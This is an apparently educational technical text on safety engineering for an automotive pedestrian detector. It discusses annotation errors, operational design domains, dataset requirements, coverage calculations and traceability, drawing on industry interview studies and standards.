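
Interviews in the Swedish car industry help to explain where bad labels come from. For *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies, then a workshop with 25 participants. Interviewees had trouble specifying the data at all. One asked how to tell whether a dataset has enough children and enough variety among them. Another said that the same type of object gets different classes in different images because hundreds of labellers read the specification differently. It was also unclear whether an unsure labeller should guess or mark the object as unclear.

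Workshop participants voted on which annotation problems mattered most. Consistency came first with five of the 31 votes (16%), but several other problems got four, and pixel precision got none. In the relabelled datasets, wrong classes are much rarer than badly fitting boxes, which seems to contradict the interviewees. Both findings can be true if a wrong class does more damage than a loose box. Most of the scooter riders could also be mislabelled even if the class error rate is only 1%.

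The supply chain makes guidelines harder to get right. Carmakers traditionally write a specification, ask several suppliers for offers and choose one. According to Heyn and colleagues, this works badly for data, because teams learn what they need only after collecting, labelling and examining some of it. One supplier receives abstract requirements, such as never missing a pedestrian, and has to turn them into something feasible. Some carmakers now look for partners who will let them change the specification without negotiating a new contract each time.

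Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, looked more closely at labelling errors. They held 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK, and sorted the problems into 18 types:

| Group | Error types |
|---|---|
| Completeness | missing attributes; no feedback loop; privacy and compliance omissions; omitted edge cases; selection bias; unsynchronised sensors |
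| Accuracy | wrong class; box errors; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; errors driven by bias |
| Consistency | disagreement between labellers; ambiguous instructions; ignorance of the purpose; poor hand-offs; limited review and logging; lack of standards; misaligned labels across sensors |

Several of these are causes of bad labels more than errors in themselves. For example, insufficient guidance leads labellers to choose wrong classes and to disagree with each other. One interviewee was unsure whether a pedestrian on a scooter was "relevant" and needed a label, and others blamed the lack of any way to flag unusual cases. The detector then performs unreliably in those cases. Another team used a list of classes from the US that had no class for trams, so labellers could not record them properly. Software can also introduce bias. When a program proposes labels and people approve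 them too readily, its mistakes enter the ground truth and the next model learns them.

Poor hand-offs occur when a carmaker's requirements pass through several companies and reach the labellers incomplete or altered. The labellers may then not know what their labels are for. A labeller who knows that a car will brake based on the bounding boxes has a reason to ask about a woman on a scooter, but one who has only been told to mark "relevant pedestrians" may skip her.

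The interviews cannot establish how often any of these errors occur. Saeeda and colleagues began with 64 types of problem and dropped those that came up three times or fewer, so the 18 are the problems that experts talk about most. People tend to remember errors that caused arguments or expensive rework, and they cannot report a wrong rule that all their colleagues share and no test has exposed. Four practitioners later reviewed the list and found it useful, for instance as a checklist for new projects, but this does not show that it is complete. Saeeda and colleagues also equate a kappa of 0.8 between the two researchers who coded the transcripts with 80% agreement. This is true only if chance agreement is zero. With chance agreement at 0.50, a kappa of 0.8 would mean 90% agreement.

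*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, concerns the annotation requirements themselves. It has the same list of participants, so it adds detail but not independent support. The main challenges it reports are edge cases, ambiguity, changing requirements, inconsistency and limited resources. Participants could not say whether a construction worker is a pedestrian, and they warned that labellers interpret "mark only visible parts" in different ways. One considered it contradictory to want a guideline that is concise and also covers every case, and an expert in the other paper did complain about guidelines of 140 pages. Teams therefore revise the rules as new cases turn up, so batches in the same dataset can follow different versions. Participants recommended recording which version each batch followed, so that a team can at least find the images it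 needs to relabel.

### DARS

Peng and colleagues designed DARS to make guidelines easier to agree on and to check. Before labelling begins, the carmaker, the supplier and the labelling company fill in an Annotation Negotiation Card. It has six fields:

- the goals of the system and the model
- the operating context and the mix of data
- ethical and legal limits
- tools and classes
- quality checks and feedback
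- control of changes to the guideline

The example card requires that at least 15% of the road users in the dataset are on e-scooters, and that labellers find more than 99% of all road users. A team that filled in such a card would have had to discuss e-scooters before labelling began.

The parties then turn the card into separate requirements for the labellers. Standard scenarios contain the ordinary rules, such as the definition of a pedestrian. Edge-case scenarios deal with rare or ambiguous situations that still belong in the dataset. In exception scenarios, the labeller flags the image instead of labelling it as usual, for instance because it is too blurred or shows a rural road when the system is only for cities. The rule on reflections is an edge case:

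| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Link to the card | Operating context and mix of data |
| Stimulus | An object appears on a reflective surface without a corresponding physical object in 3D space |
| Context | An urban environment |
| Response | The labeller ignores the object |
| Rationale | Reflections create ghost targets, which lead to false braking |
| Acceptance criterion | Random checks find no boxes on reflections |

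The rationale is useful because it explains the purpose to labellers, many of whom don't know it. The wording is still ambiguous, because a reflection of a man across the street does have a corresponding physical object, the man, even though he is not behind the glass. The template also asks for an example picture, which would probably clear this up faster than another sentence.

Some acceptance criteria are harder to apply. One example in the template is that a labeller's box should overlap the true box by 95%. This is difficult to check when a car hides a child's legs, because the true box is also someone's estimate.

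Peng and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They worked through one simplified example, based on the safety case for SMIRK, and compared DARS with 44 root causes of the 18 error types. By their count, the card addresses 29 of the causes and the individual requirements address 18, with some overlap, and DARS addresses at least one cause of every error type. They made these judgements themselves, and Saeeda is an author of both the error list and DARS. Feedback from industry has been positive but informal, and they have yet to try DARS in a working labelling project. The count shows that DARS has a place to record a remedy for most of the causes, but not that labellers make fewer mistakes. Peng and colleagues accept that a template cannot prevent tiredness or too much trust in software.

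The quality checks also depend on the card. In the example, auditors review 10% of the labels each week against the agreed rules. They would catch a labeller who missed a scooter rider, but if the carmaker, the supplier and the labelling company had all forgotten kneeling people when they agreed the rules, the auditors would probably pass images in which kneeling people were unlabelled.

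## How an operational design domain is defined

Engineers use the operational design domain to record the decision about where a system has to work. In the DARS example, labellers need that decision before they can flag a picture of a rural road when the system is only for cities.

### The definition

SAE International's J3016, which also sets out the levels of automation, defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". Its examples are environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The wording is the same in the 2018 and 2021 editions. ASAM, an industry association that writes standards for vehicle development and testing, quotes both editions in its concept paper on ODDs.

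*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) traces the concept of an operational design domain to the car industry. Aircraft engineers already specified operating conditions as the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must work properly. *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), by the French transport ministry's DGITM, also starts from J3016.

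In Jackson's relation E, S ⊢ R, an ODD is part of the assumptions E, because engineers rely on the listed conditions when they argue that the requirement R holds. It is also part of R, because the system has to work everywhere inside the ODD. Narrowing the ODD therefore makes the safety argument easier but the product less useful.

J3016 applies the term ODD only to driving automation, which does not include standalone emergency braking. Engineers use the term more widely, and ASAM (2025) lists driver assistance among the uses of OpenODD, its format for writing ODDs.

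### The ODD, the road and the operator's restrictions

ASAM's concept paper uses "operational domain" for the real world around the vehicle and "ODD" for what the system is designed to handle. If it starts to snow on a car whose ODD excludes snow, the operational domain changes and the car is outside its ODD, but the ODD stays the same. Each feature has only one ODD, so a motorway feature that works by day and by night has a single ODD that includes both.

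An operator can add its own restrictions. For example, a taxi company whose cars have an ODD that includes rain may still keep them in the depot when a storm is forecast, or out of a city until its staff know the streets. It can lift these restrictions without new evidence about the cars, whereas widening the ODD requires showing that the cars are safe in the added conditions. ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, 2023) is meant partly for service providers who use ODD attributes to set the limits of a service area. ASAM (2022) presented OpenODD as a way to help public authorities decide whether a vehicle may drive in their area.

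The terminology is inconsistent. Shakeri's *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs Current Practices Standards and a Systematic Approach* lists 13 overlapping terms from standards and research, including "operating conditions", "ODD boundary" and "operational world model". Kaakai and colleagues use "operational domain" for a written specification of the conditions an aircraft should expect, while ASAM uses it for the world itself. A carmaker and an aircraft maker could therefore agree on a sentence about the operational domain but understand it differently.

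### What the standard taxonomies contain

Engineers usually choose ODD attributes from a taxonomy, an ordered list of conditions. The British Standards Institution published one in 2020 as PAS 1883, and ISO 34503 builds on it. Both sort the conditions into the same main categories:

| Category | Examples of attributes |
|---|---|
| Scenery | region, type of road, lane width and markings, junctions, road surface |
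| Environmental conditions | rain, wind, fog, light, radio connectivity |
| Dynamic elements | types of road user, traffic density, the vehicle's own speed |

The taxonomies list conditions but include little about behaviour. An ODD that includes pedestrians covers people waiting at the kerb as well as a child who runs out between parked cars. ASAM deliberately separates conditions from behaviour, and once engineers add what the road users do, the description becomes a scenario. This keeps ODDs short, but some assumptions have no obvious entry in any of the categories. For example, the emergency braking system relies on people not staying hidden until the last moment.

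PAS 1883 states that its list of attributes can never be exhaustive. ASAM therefore asks only for relative completeness, which means that every attribute in the chosen taxonomy must be classified as inside or outside the ODD, but the taxonomy need not contain everything that matters.

### Restrictive and permissive ODDs

ASAM published the OpenODD concept in February 2022 and version 1.0.0 of the standard in April 2025. OpenODD lets engineers write an ODD in a form that programs can read, for example as a table or in YAML, a common text format for structured data. One aim of the concept was to classify every situation as either inside or outside the ODD.

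The concept paper describes two modes for handling conditions that the ODD does not mention. In restrictive mode they are outside the ODD, and in permissive mode they are inside. A blank ODD therefore allows nothing in restrictive mode and everything in permissive mode. ASAM points out that a permissive ODD with no limit on lane width would include lanes 1.5 metres wide, which are probably too narrow for a car of ordinary size.

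Suppose the taxonomy has an entry for smoke, but the engineers who write the ODD for the pedestrian detector forget it. In restrictive mode, a street full of smoke is outside the ODD, so the manufacturer has promised too little and the system is available less often. In permissive mode, the manufacturer has promised that the detector works in smoke, although nobody has tested it.

This makes restrictive mode the safer choice, but it protects only against omissions from the ODD, not omissions from the taxonomy. If everything unmentioned in the taxonomy were outside the ODD, the car could not drive down any street, because no taxonomy mentions the colour of the house fronts. In practice, engineers apply the restrictive rule only to attributes that the taxonomy names. A condition that the taxonomy's writers forgot, such as a person's posture, therefore counts as permitted in both modes.

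### An ODD for the pedestrian detector

A short restrictive ODD for the emergency braking system might look like this:

| Category | Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | city streets |
| Scenery | Road surface | asphalt, dry or wet |
| Environmental conditions | Rainfall | 0 to 7.6 mm an hour |
| Environmental conditions | Light at road level | at least 5 lux |
| Dynamic elements | Road users | pedestrians, riders, motor vehicles |
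| Dynamic elements | Speed of the car | 10 to 50 km/h |
| Conditional rule | | if the road surface is wet, the speed of the car is at most 40 km/h |

The conditional rule follows from the earlier braking calculation. The detector reports people within 25 metres, and on a wet road the car needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h. From 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, it needs

5.6 + 11.1² / (2 × 4) = 21.0 metres,

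about the same as from 50 km/h on a dry road. Two separate ranges for surface and speed could not express this, because they would have to allow 50 km/h in both cases or forbid it in both.

Suppose the car is driving at 50 km/h on a dry autumn afternoon and comes to a stretch covered with damp leaves. One engineer may say that the asphalt is dry, so the car is inside its ODD. Another may call the surface wet, which puts the car 10 km/h over the limit. A third may say that leaves are not asphalt, so restrictive mode excludes them at any speed. If the leaves are as slippery as a wet road, the car cannot stop within the detector's range at that speed.

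An operational design domain can replace "dry or wet" with the physical quantity that matters, for instance "the tyres allow a deceleration of at least 7 m/s²". This determines whether a road covered in slippery leaves is inside the domain, but the car can measure its grip only when it brakes. If it uses its wipers to detect a wet road instead, it will classify the leaf-covered road as dry when the wipers are off.

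Precise definitions often depend on quantities that a vehicle cannot measure. An example in ASAM's concept paper defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm an hour with drops larger than 1 mm. A weather station can measure both, but an ordinary rain sensor only detects water on the windscreen. ASAM expects engineers to want clear criteria for detecting at run time that a vehicle is leaving its ODD. If nothing on board can measure an attribute, they therefore need a substitute for it or someone outside the car to check it.

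### What a machine can check

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) expresses the ISO 34503 taxonomy in Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuring software. Its template gives each attribute a type, a range and often a default value. An engineer creates an ODD by filling in the template, and a program checks the entries. If they pass, the program exports the ODD in a standard data format, which another tool can turn into a tree diagram for human reviewers.

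In the example, lanes must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres wide, and the engineer has to choose between left-hand and right-hand traffic because the template has no default. The speed limit of a lane must be between 0 and 30, so the program accepts 15 but rejects 31 with an error message that gives the rule and the line of code. The speed limit has no unit, which ASAM's concept paper would not allow.

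A similar program could catch several mistakes in the ODD for the emergency braking system. It would reject the word "moderate" where the template expects rainfall in millimetres. It would also reject a test filed as inside the ODD if the car drives at 45 km/h on a wet road, above the 40 km/h limit. But it could not check whether that limit is right, or detect that the template has no attribute for leaves. If worn tyres limit braking to 3 m/s² on a wet road, the car needs 26 metres to stop from 40 km/h, one metre more than the detector's range, and the program would still accept the ODD.

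Skoglund and colleagues judged that their work fulfilled five of eight criteria and partly fulfilled the other three: readability, traceability and support for running tests. The code does not refer directly to the taxonomy, so a person has to translate between the two and could get the meaning wrong. They call their work an initial proof of concept that may contain errors.

### Use cases and expert judgement

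Engineers who have a format for an ODD still have to decide what to write in it. For *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) asked 13 people how their organizations define an ODD. Seven worked for two suppliers, four for three carmakers, one for a research company and one for the Swedish Transport Administration.

Two interviewees described opposite procedures. One starts with a use case, such as braking for pedestrians in a city, and explores the situations where it would arise. The team then analyses the state of the vehicle and its surroundings in those situations to define the ODD. The other starts with an initial ODD and derives the use cases from it. The team drops the use cases that do not fit, learns what the system can do, then widens the ODD and takes up more use cases.

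With either procedure, the interviewees had no good way to argue that the result was complete. They lacked words for conditions that are not expressed as numbers. For example, nobody knew exactly what "good weather" meant. Teams also made assumptions about the surroundings, such as that some measured motion is linear, without recording them as assumptions. The developers who wrote the functions often had no part in defining the ODD, so they could not easily tell an assumption from a fact.

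Teams did not know the real conditions well, so they tended to begin with a very narrow ODD and extend it in small steps as they proved each step safe. Interviewees complained that this made development slow and systems overcautious. Starting narrow is still defensible, because a wider ODD would promise performance that nobody has tested.

Most interviewees thought the J3016 definition was incomplete. One major omission they mentioned was the state of the vehicle itself, such as what its sensors can do. They also raised the driver's behaviour, such as whether a system may operate when the driver is drunk or distracted. This is a fair question for emergency braking, because the safety argument may depend on an attentive driver also braking.

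Heyn and colleagues checked the problems with a focus group of only four interviewees and kept those that a simple majority confirmed, so the list shows what kinds of difficulty occur but not how common they are. All 13 interviewees complained that there was no standard format. ISO 34503 and OpenODD have since partly provided one, but neither supplies the missing argument for completeness.

### Risk assessment

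Another approach is to define the domain by risk. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how often the system would meet each one and how bad the result would be, and exclude conditions in which they cannot make the risk low enough. For the detector, they might find that unlit streets are common enough, and its miss rate there high enough, to justify the lower limit on light. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees recommended using the exposure estimates from the hazard analysis in this way. Lee and colleagues proposed a statistical version in 2020, which Skoglund and colleagues describe as mapping the geographic regions where the risk is acceptable.

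This gives every exclusion a reason that a reviewer can question. The method is also circular, because engineers cannot estimate how often a car meets unlit streets until they have some idea of where it will drive. They have to begin with a provisional ODD and repeat the process. The method also covers only hazards that somebody has listed.

### Data categories in aviation

Kaakai and colleagues begin with the operating conditions of the whole aircraft and divide them among its parts. Each part, down to the learned model, gets its own ODD. The parameters describe the environment, the operation of the aircraft and the health of the system, so the ODD also specifies whether the component must still work after, for example, a sensor failure. Some of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees found this kind of information missing from J3016.

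One example is a learned component for take-off. Its ODD covers altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, and speeds up to Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft often take off faster than that, so the designers either meant to exclude them or missed a requirement and will discover it in service. There are too few records of take-offs below sea level to train the model on, so the model's own ODD starts at sea level, and the software around it has to handle take-offs below that.

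Kaakai and colleagues then sort the data that the model could meet:

| Category | Meaning | Example for the take-off model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | well inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Corner case | several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Outlier | outside the ODD | any take-off below sea level |
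| Inlier | inside only because of a data error | 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 |
| Novelty | inside by the listed parameters, but should be outside | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, in air of a temperature the ODD ignores |

For each category, engineers can ask what the model might do wrong and what would limit the damage. They might add a monitor for extreme values to handle edge cases, or compare independent sensors to catch inliers.

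Novelty is the hardest to deal with. The speed and altitude look normal, but because the designers left out air temperature, the model gives a response suited to a different speed. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may not detect such data, since designers who knew which feature to monitor would have made it a parameter of the ODD. The pedestrian detector could have the same problem if its windscreen misted up on the inside. Rain, light and speed would all be within their limits, and because of a specification gap in the ODD, no attribute would show that mist was blocking most of the camera's view.

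The paper defines its terms carefully but reports no experiment. It came from an industry committee's work on a standard for machine learning components in aviation, and Kaakai and colleagues say that its validation depends largely on whether the committee agrees on it and regulators later accept it.

### Recorded data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, work in the opposite direction and calculate the ODD from records of past operation. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the measured conditions, such as altitude and speed. The method gives every point i an affinity αᵢ, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance along a bell-shaped curve. For any new condition x, it combines the affinities of all N points:

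α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) (1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

For example, if two recorded points each give a new condition an affinity of 0.5, the combined value is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The condition is inside the ODD if this value reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developers hold back some records and choose what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. If they also know that some conditions are definitely outside the ODD, the program narrows the nearest curves until those conditions' values fall well below the threshold.

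Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two experimental systems that help aircraft avoid collisions, one by vertical and one by horizontal manoeuvres. The true ODD was known for both, so they could check the calculated one against it, using a million test conditions and a threshold meant to exclude 10% of valid conditions:

| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
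| Accepted conditions that were truly inside | over 99% | over 99% |
| Conditions truly inside that the method accepted | 59% | 46% |

The method rarely accepted invalid conditions, but it rejected about half of the valid ones. The 10% target applies to conditions like those in the records, and the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the true ODD.

A simpler approach draws the tightest outline without dents around all the points, but this also encloses any holes between them. In a separate test with the vertical system, Christensen and colleagues removed one region from the ODD. The simple outline wrongly accepted 55% of test points in that region. Their own method accepted 4%, and about 0.6% after they supplied examples of excluded conditions.

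Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result shows where data are dense, not necessarily where operation is safe. If drivers often speed on wet roads, the ODD will include that behaviour. They have not tested what happens when conditions in service differ from those in the records. They intend the method to support expert judgement, especially where experts know little.

The method has two further difficulties for a pedestrian detector. It can use only conditions that somebody measured, so if the recordings do not include whether the windscreen was misted, the calculated ODD will omit that condition. And if the team calculates the ODD from the detector's own training data, the two will match whatever the data lack, so comparing them cannot show whether the dataset is good enough for the street.

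### A test of transfer: farm machinery

Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, tried to apply the car industry's scheme to tractors and combine harvesters. The scheme's categories of scenery, environment and dynamic objects remain useful on a farm, but they are not enough, because the machine changes the field as it works. For example, the cutter bar reduces a crop's height from 70 cm to 20 cm. Felske and colleagues therefore add a category for the process, in which an attribute has a starting value, a trigger and a final value.

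They also adapt OpenODD's two modes. An attribute that the ODD does not mention is outside it, but an attribute that it does mention includes everything under it unless the engineers narrow it down. The entry "tractors" therefore means all tractors. This saves a great deal of writing, but it brings back the risk of permissive mode within every attribute listed. In an ODD for the pedestrian detector, the entry "pedestrians" would include the man kneeling to change a tyre, even if no one had thought of him.

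Felske and colleagues refine an ODD by comparing it with imagined scenarios and changing one or the other when they conflict. Their example ODD for an autonomous tractor initially covers all fields in Europe. After six scenarios, it covers only German fields with slopes of up to 10%, without snow or frozen soil, and with visibility of at least 50 metres. The examples are deliberately simplified and involve no real machine, so they show that the format can describe farm work, but not that an ODD written this way makes the work safer.

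An ODD can be defined to fit what a system already does. In one scenario from Felske and colleagues, a very tall person stands at the edge of the field. Their hypothetical detector might mistake this person for a tree, so they refine the ODD to exclude people who are 2 metres tall or more.

The ODD now matches what the detector can do, but excluding tall people differs from limiting slopes. A farmer can look up the slope of a field and keep the tractor off it if it is too steep, but can't keep tall people from walking past. The tractor is still required not to hit them, and placing them outside the ODD only means that the manufacturer hasn't promised it will meet that requirement. If a man 2.05 metres tall steps onto the field, the tractor is outside its ODD but can't detect this, because it classifies him as a tree.

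## From operating domain to dataset requirements

In addition to the ODD, a team collecting images for the pedestrian detector needs to know which conditions to photograph, in which combinations and how often. Engineers specify this in dataset requirements, which are checkable statements of what a training, validation or test set must contain.

### Attributes and ranges

The ODD for the emergency braking system supplies some of the attributes, such as light, rainfall, road surface and speed. For the people in front of the car it has only the entry "pedestrians", so the team has to add attributes that describe them. It might end up with ten attributes of four values each:

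| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | day; dusk or dawn; night above 20 lux; night at 5 to 20 lux |
| Rainfall, mm an hour | none; up to 2.5; 2.5 to 5; 5 to 7.6 |
| Road surface | dry; damp; wet; puddles |
| Speed of the car, km/h | 10 to 20; 20 to 30; 30 to 40; 40 to 50 |
| Distance to the person, metres | under 10; 10 to 15; 15 to 20; 20 to 25 |
| Height of the person, metres | under 1.2; 1.2 to 1.5; 1.5 to 1.8; over 1.8 |
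| Posture | standing; walking; running; kneeling or sitting |
| Hidden part of the body | none; up to a quarter; up to a half; more |
| Clothing | dark; medium; light; reflective |
| Place | at a crossing; elsewhere on the road; at the kerb; between parked cars |

The detector should perform about equally well throughout each range. If it finds nearly everyone at 20 lux but few people at 5 lux, a single range for both would hide the failures at 5 lux. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) calls this the uniformity hypothesis, under which engineers keep dividing a class of situations until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples in it. Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone can do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the classes as fine as possible.

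### Which combinations to require

Ten attributes with four values each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 full combinations. The ODD excludes some of them because it limits the car to 40 km/h on wet roads. If damp roads and roads with puddles also count as wet, this limit excludes 196,608 combinations, but far too many remain to photograph.

Software testers often cover only pairs of values. There are 45 ways to choose two attributes out of ten, and each choice has 4 × 4 combinations of values:

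45 × 16 = 720 pairs

For triples, the same calculation gives 120 × 64 = 7,680. The rule for wet roads removes three of the 720 pairs, which leaves 717. An image of one pedestrian has a value for each attribute, so it covers 45 pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen images can cover all 717.

Pairwise coverage assumes that one or two conditions are enough to trigger a failure. This is often reasonable for hand-written code, where a typical mistake is a branch that mishandles a particular value and so fails whenever that value occurs. The assumption is less likely to hold for a detector, because rain, darkness, distance and dark clothing all make a person harder to see, and the detector may detect a person under any two of these conditions but miss one under all four.

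Suppose that a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in general but 80% of them in one bad combination. In a test set where all values are equally common and independent of each other, the miss rate for a pair of values within that combination depends on how many attributes the combination involves:

| Attributes in the bad combination | Miss rate measured for the pair |
|---|---|
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 21.5% |
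| 4 | 6.9% |
| 5 | 3.2% |

With a 7% limit on the miss rate for each pair of attributes, the test would expose a problem that involves up to three attributes, but one that involves four would narrowly pass. If the test images followed the frequencies on the road instead, even a problem with three could pass. For example, if children are 5% of the pedestrians on rainy nights and the detector misses 80% of the children and 2% of the adults, the miss rate for rainy nights is 5.9%, which is below the limit.

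D'Amour and Heller's experiments with image classifiers give this assumption mixed support. A single kind of image damage, such as blur, exposed large differences between models, so testing one condition at a time can reveal a lot. But the models' weaknesses varied with the random seed, so engineers cannot assume that the combinations of conditions that caused problems for the last version of a detector are the right ones to test in the next.

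Wiesbrock raises another objection to combinatorial testing, which is that a pairwise test set contains roughly equal numbers of common and rare cases, so its average score does not estimate how often the system will fail in use. He reports that in a simple experiment even rough statistical models of the surroundings did significantly better than combinatorial selection. This is a good argument against using pairwise tests to estimate an overall miss rate, but they can still be used to look for weak spots, as long as the team reads the scores separately.

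A team can also require larger combinations of conditions when the hazard analysis gives a reason. For example, a child who steps out from between parked cars at night is small, partly hidden and close to the vehicle when first visible to the camera. The team would explicitly require that combination and leave most other triples to chance.

### How many images

One image for each pair shows that the pair is present in the data, but says almost nothing about the miss rate. Wiesbrock uses a standard formula for the number n of independent test cases:

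n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and p is the rate the team expects. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted risks of failing a good detector and passing a bad one, and both are 1.645 for risks of 5%. If p₀ is 7% and p is 3.5%, the formula gives about 430 images. The detector passes if it misses no more than 21 of the people in them.

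With the values spread evenly, each pair occurs in one image out of 16, so 430 images for every pair need a test set of

430 × 16 = 6,880 images.

Testing triples requires 27,520 images, and testing full combinations requires about 450 million. Even if the team tests only pairs, a detector with a true miss rate of 3.5% for people under all conditions would fail about 36 of the 717 tests by chance. The team needs to decide before testing how to handle such failures, for example by repeating the test with new images.

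Stricter limits soon make testing on real photographs impractical. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a train must detect 99.9999% of people on the track. If the true failure rate is half the permitted one, the formula requires over 31 million test cases with a person on the track. He recommends combining the method with simulation, because obtaining that many labelled images takes too long.

The images also have to be independent. A video of one child crossing one street may contain 430 frames, but they all show the same encounter.

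### Four kinds of dataset requirement

The safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* sorts data requirements into four kinds, following a scheme by Ashmore and colleagues: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the pedestrian detector, one requirement of each kind might be:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Every image comes from a camera behind the windscreen of a car on a city street. |
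| Completeness | Every permitted pair of values occurs in at least 430 test images from different encounters. |
| Accuracy | Reviewers pick 1,000 people at least 40 pixels tall, and no more than 10 of them lack a box. |
| Balance | Each of the four levels of light supplies 20% to 30% of the pedestrians in the training set. |

A relevance requirement excludes images that the detector will never receive, such as photographs taken from the pavement, but it can also exclude too much. SMIRK, which works in simulation, requires every image with pedestrians to contain exactly one pedestrian. This simplifies a demonstration, but under the same rule, the training images for a city-street detector would include no groups of people.

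Whether a dataset is complete depends on how much coverage the team has decided is enough. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, quotes the agency's definition of a complete dataset as one that "sufficiently" covers the ODD, as specified in the data requirements. A dataset with one image for each pair could therefore be complete under one set of requirements and incomplete under another.

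KITTI's original labels would probably fail the accuracy requirement, since Penquitt and colleagues found that 2.4% of large, clear objects had no bounding box. The reviewers must sample people from the images rather than from the existing boxes, because a sample of boxes would leave out anyone who has none.

Balance concerns the proportions of different kinds of data in a dataset. The example covers only the training set. Under Kuwajima and colleagues' division of roles, the training set does not have to match the proportions agreed for the test data.

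### Records and traceability

Each requirement needs a reason and a way to check it. An entry for one combination could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 430 test images, from different encounters, show a child under 1.5 metres tall at night, in rain and within 25 metres |
| Hazard | The car does not brake for a child who crosses in the dark |
| ODD attributes | Light, rainfall |
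| Added attributes | Height, distance |
| Evidence | Readings from a light meter and rain gauge, stored with the image; height and distance from a second sensor |
| Check | A program counts the matching encounters |

As with Picard and colleagues' test of sun height, the team has to plan these readings before it collects the images.

*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021) offers a template for the whole document. It has separate headings for where the data come from, what each item must contain, how the items are distributed and how people should label them. It also has entries for unintended uses, how the writers resolved conflicting needs, and who signed the document off. A team filling in the entry on unintended uses might notice that images from city streets are unsuitable for a motorway feature.

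A second template, for the test report, lists each requirement with its result and evidence. A separate table lists the untested requirements and the reason each was not tested. This table is useful because untested requirements can otherwise be overlooked among those that passed. Hutchinson and colleagues think that a dataset test should ideally end in a simple pass or fail, and that difficulty writing such a test may be a sign that the requirement is unclear. They also warn that people may adapt the requirements to a dataset they already have. They justify the templates by analogy with software development, where similar documents are familiar.

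A list of requirements can be traced in both directions. SMIRK uses a matrix that links its data requirements to safety requirements, so a reviewer can look for gaps in either list. Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, a doctoral project presented in 2026, links the ODD to individual images. His process has five steps:

1. Describe the ODD in ordinary language.
2. Identify its dimensions, such as road type and weather.
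3. Write it formally as a set of scenarios.
4. Compare an existing dataset with those dimensions.
5. Remove images that no scenario needs, and collect new ones for scenarios with too few.

A scenario here consists of the car, the other road users and the surroundings. For each moving object, it specifies the region the object may occupy, its range of speeds and its possible paths. Logical rules exclude impossible combinations. A function maps each scenario to the images that show it, which Rabe calls its support. With this mapping, a program can check whether every scenario has any support, whether it has enough, and whether the distribution matches the ODD.

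The reverse link is useful when an image matches no scenario. Either the image is outside the ODD or the engineers forgot something when writing the scenarios, and somebody should find out which before deleting the image. If posture is not among the dimensions, a picture of a kneeling man looks like any other picture of a pedestrian by day, and a program that trims the dataset may remove it as redundant.

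Rabe writes in his abstract that the process substantially reduces a dataset while preserving performance. However, he lists the experiments that would measure this, on the driving datasets KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes, as future work.

### Coverage and representativeness

A dataset that covers rare combinations well is usually a poor picture of ordinary driving. Suppose that 20% of driving is at night, 10% is in rain and 5% of pedestrians are children. If these were independent, the share of pedestrian images with all three would be

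0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

The true share is probably lower, because few children are out late and people avoid walking in the rain. If children are 1% of the pedestrians on rainy nights, the share falls to 0.02%. A team that collected images at random would then need about 2.2 million to get 430 of these children, compared with 430,000 if these factors were independent. In a northern winter the share could be higher, since children walk to school before sunrise.

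A representative test set of 10,000 images would contain between two and ten of these children, too few to measure performance on them. If the team raises the number of these children to 430, the set is no longer representative. The executive summary of EASA's *MLEAP* project calls this trade-off necessary, because developers have to amplify rare cases for a model to learn them.

For testing, the team can partly avoid the trade-off by weighting the results. Suppose that 10% of the test images show children on rainy nights and that the detector misses 40% of them but 3% of everyone else. The raw miss rate is

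0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 40% = 6.7%.

With a true share of 0.1%, the weighted rate is

0.999 × 3% + 0.001 × 40% = 3.04%.

The second figure is an estimate of how often the detector misses a pedestrian on the road. Approving the detector on that basis would be a mistake, because it still misses two out of five children in rain and darkness.

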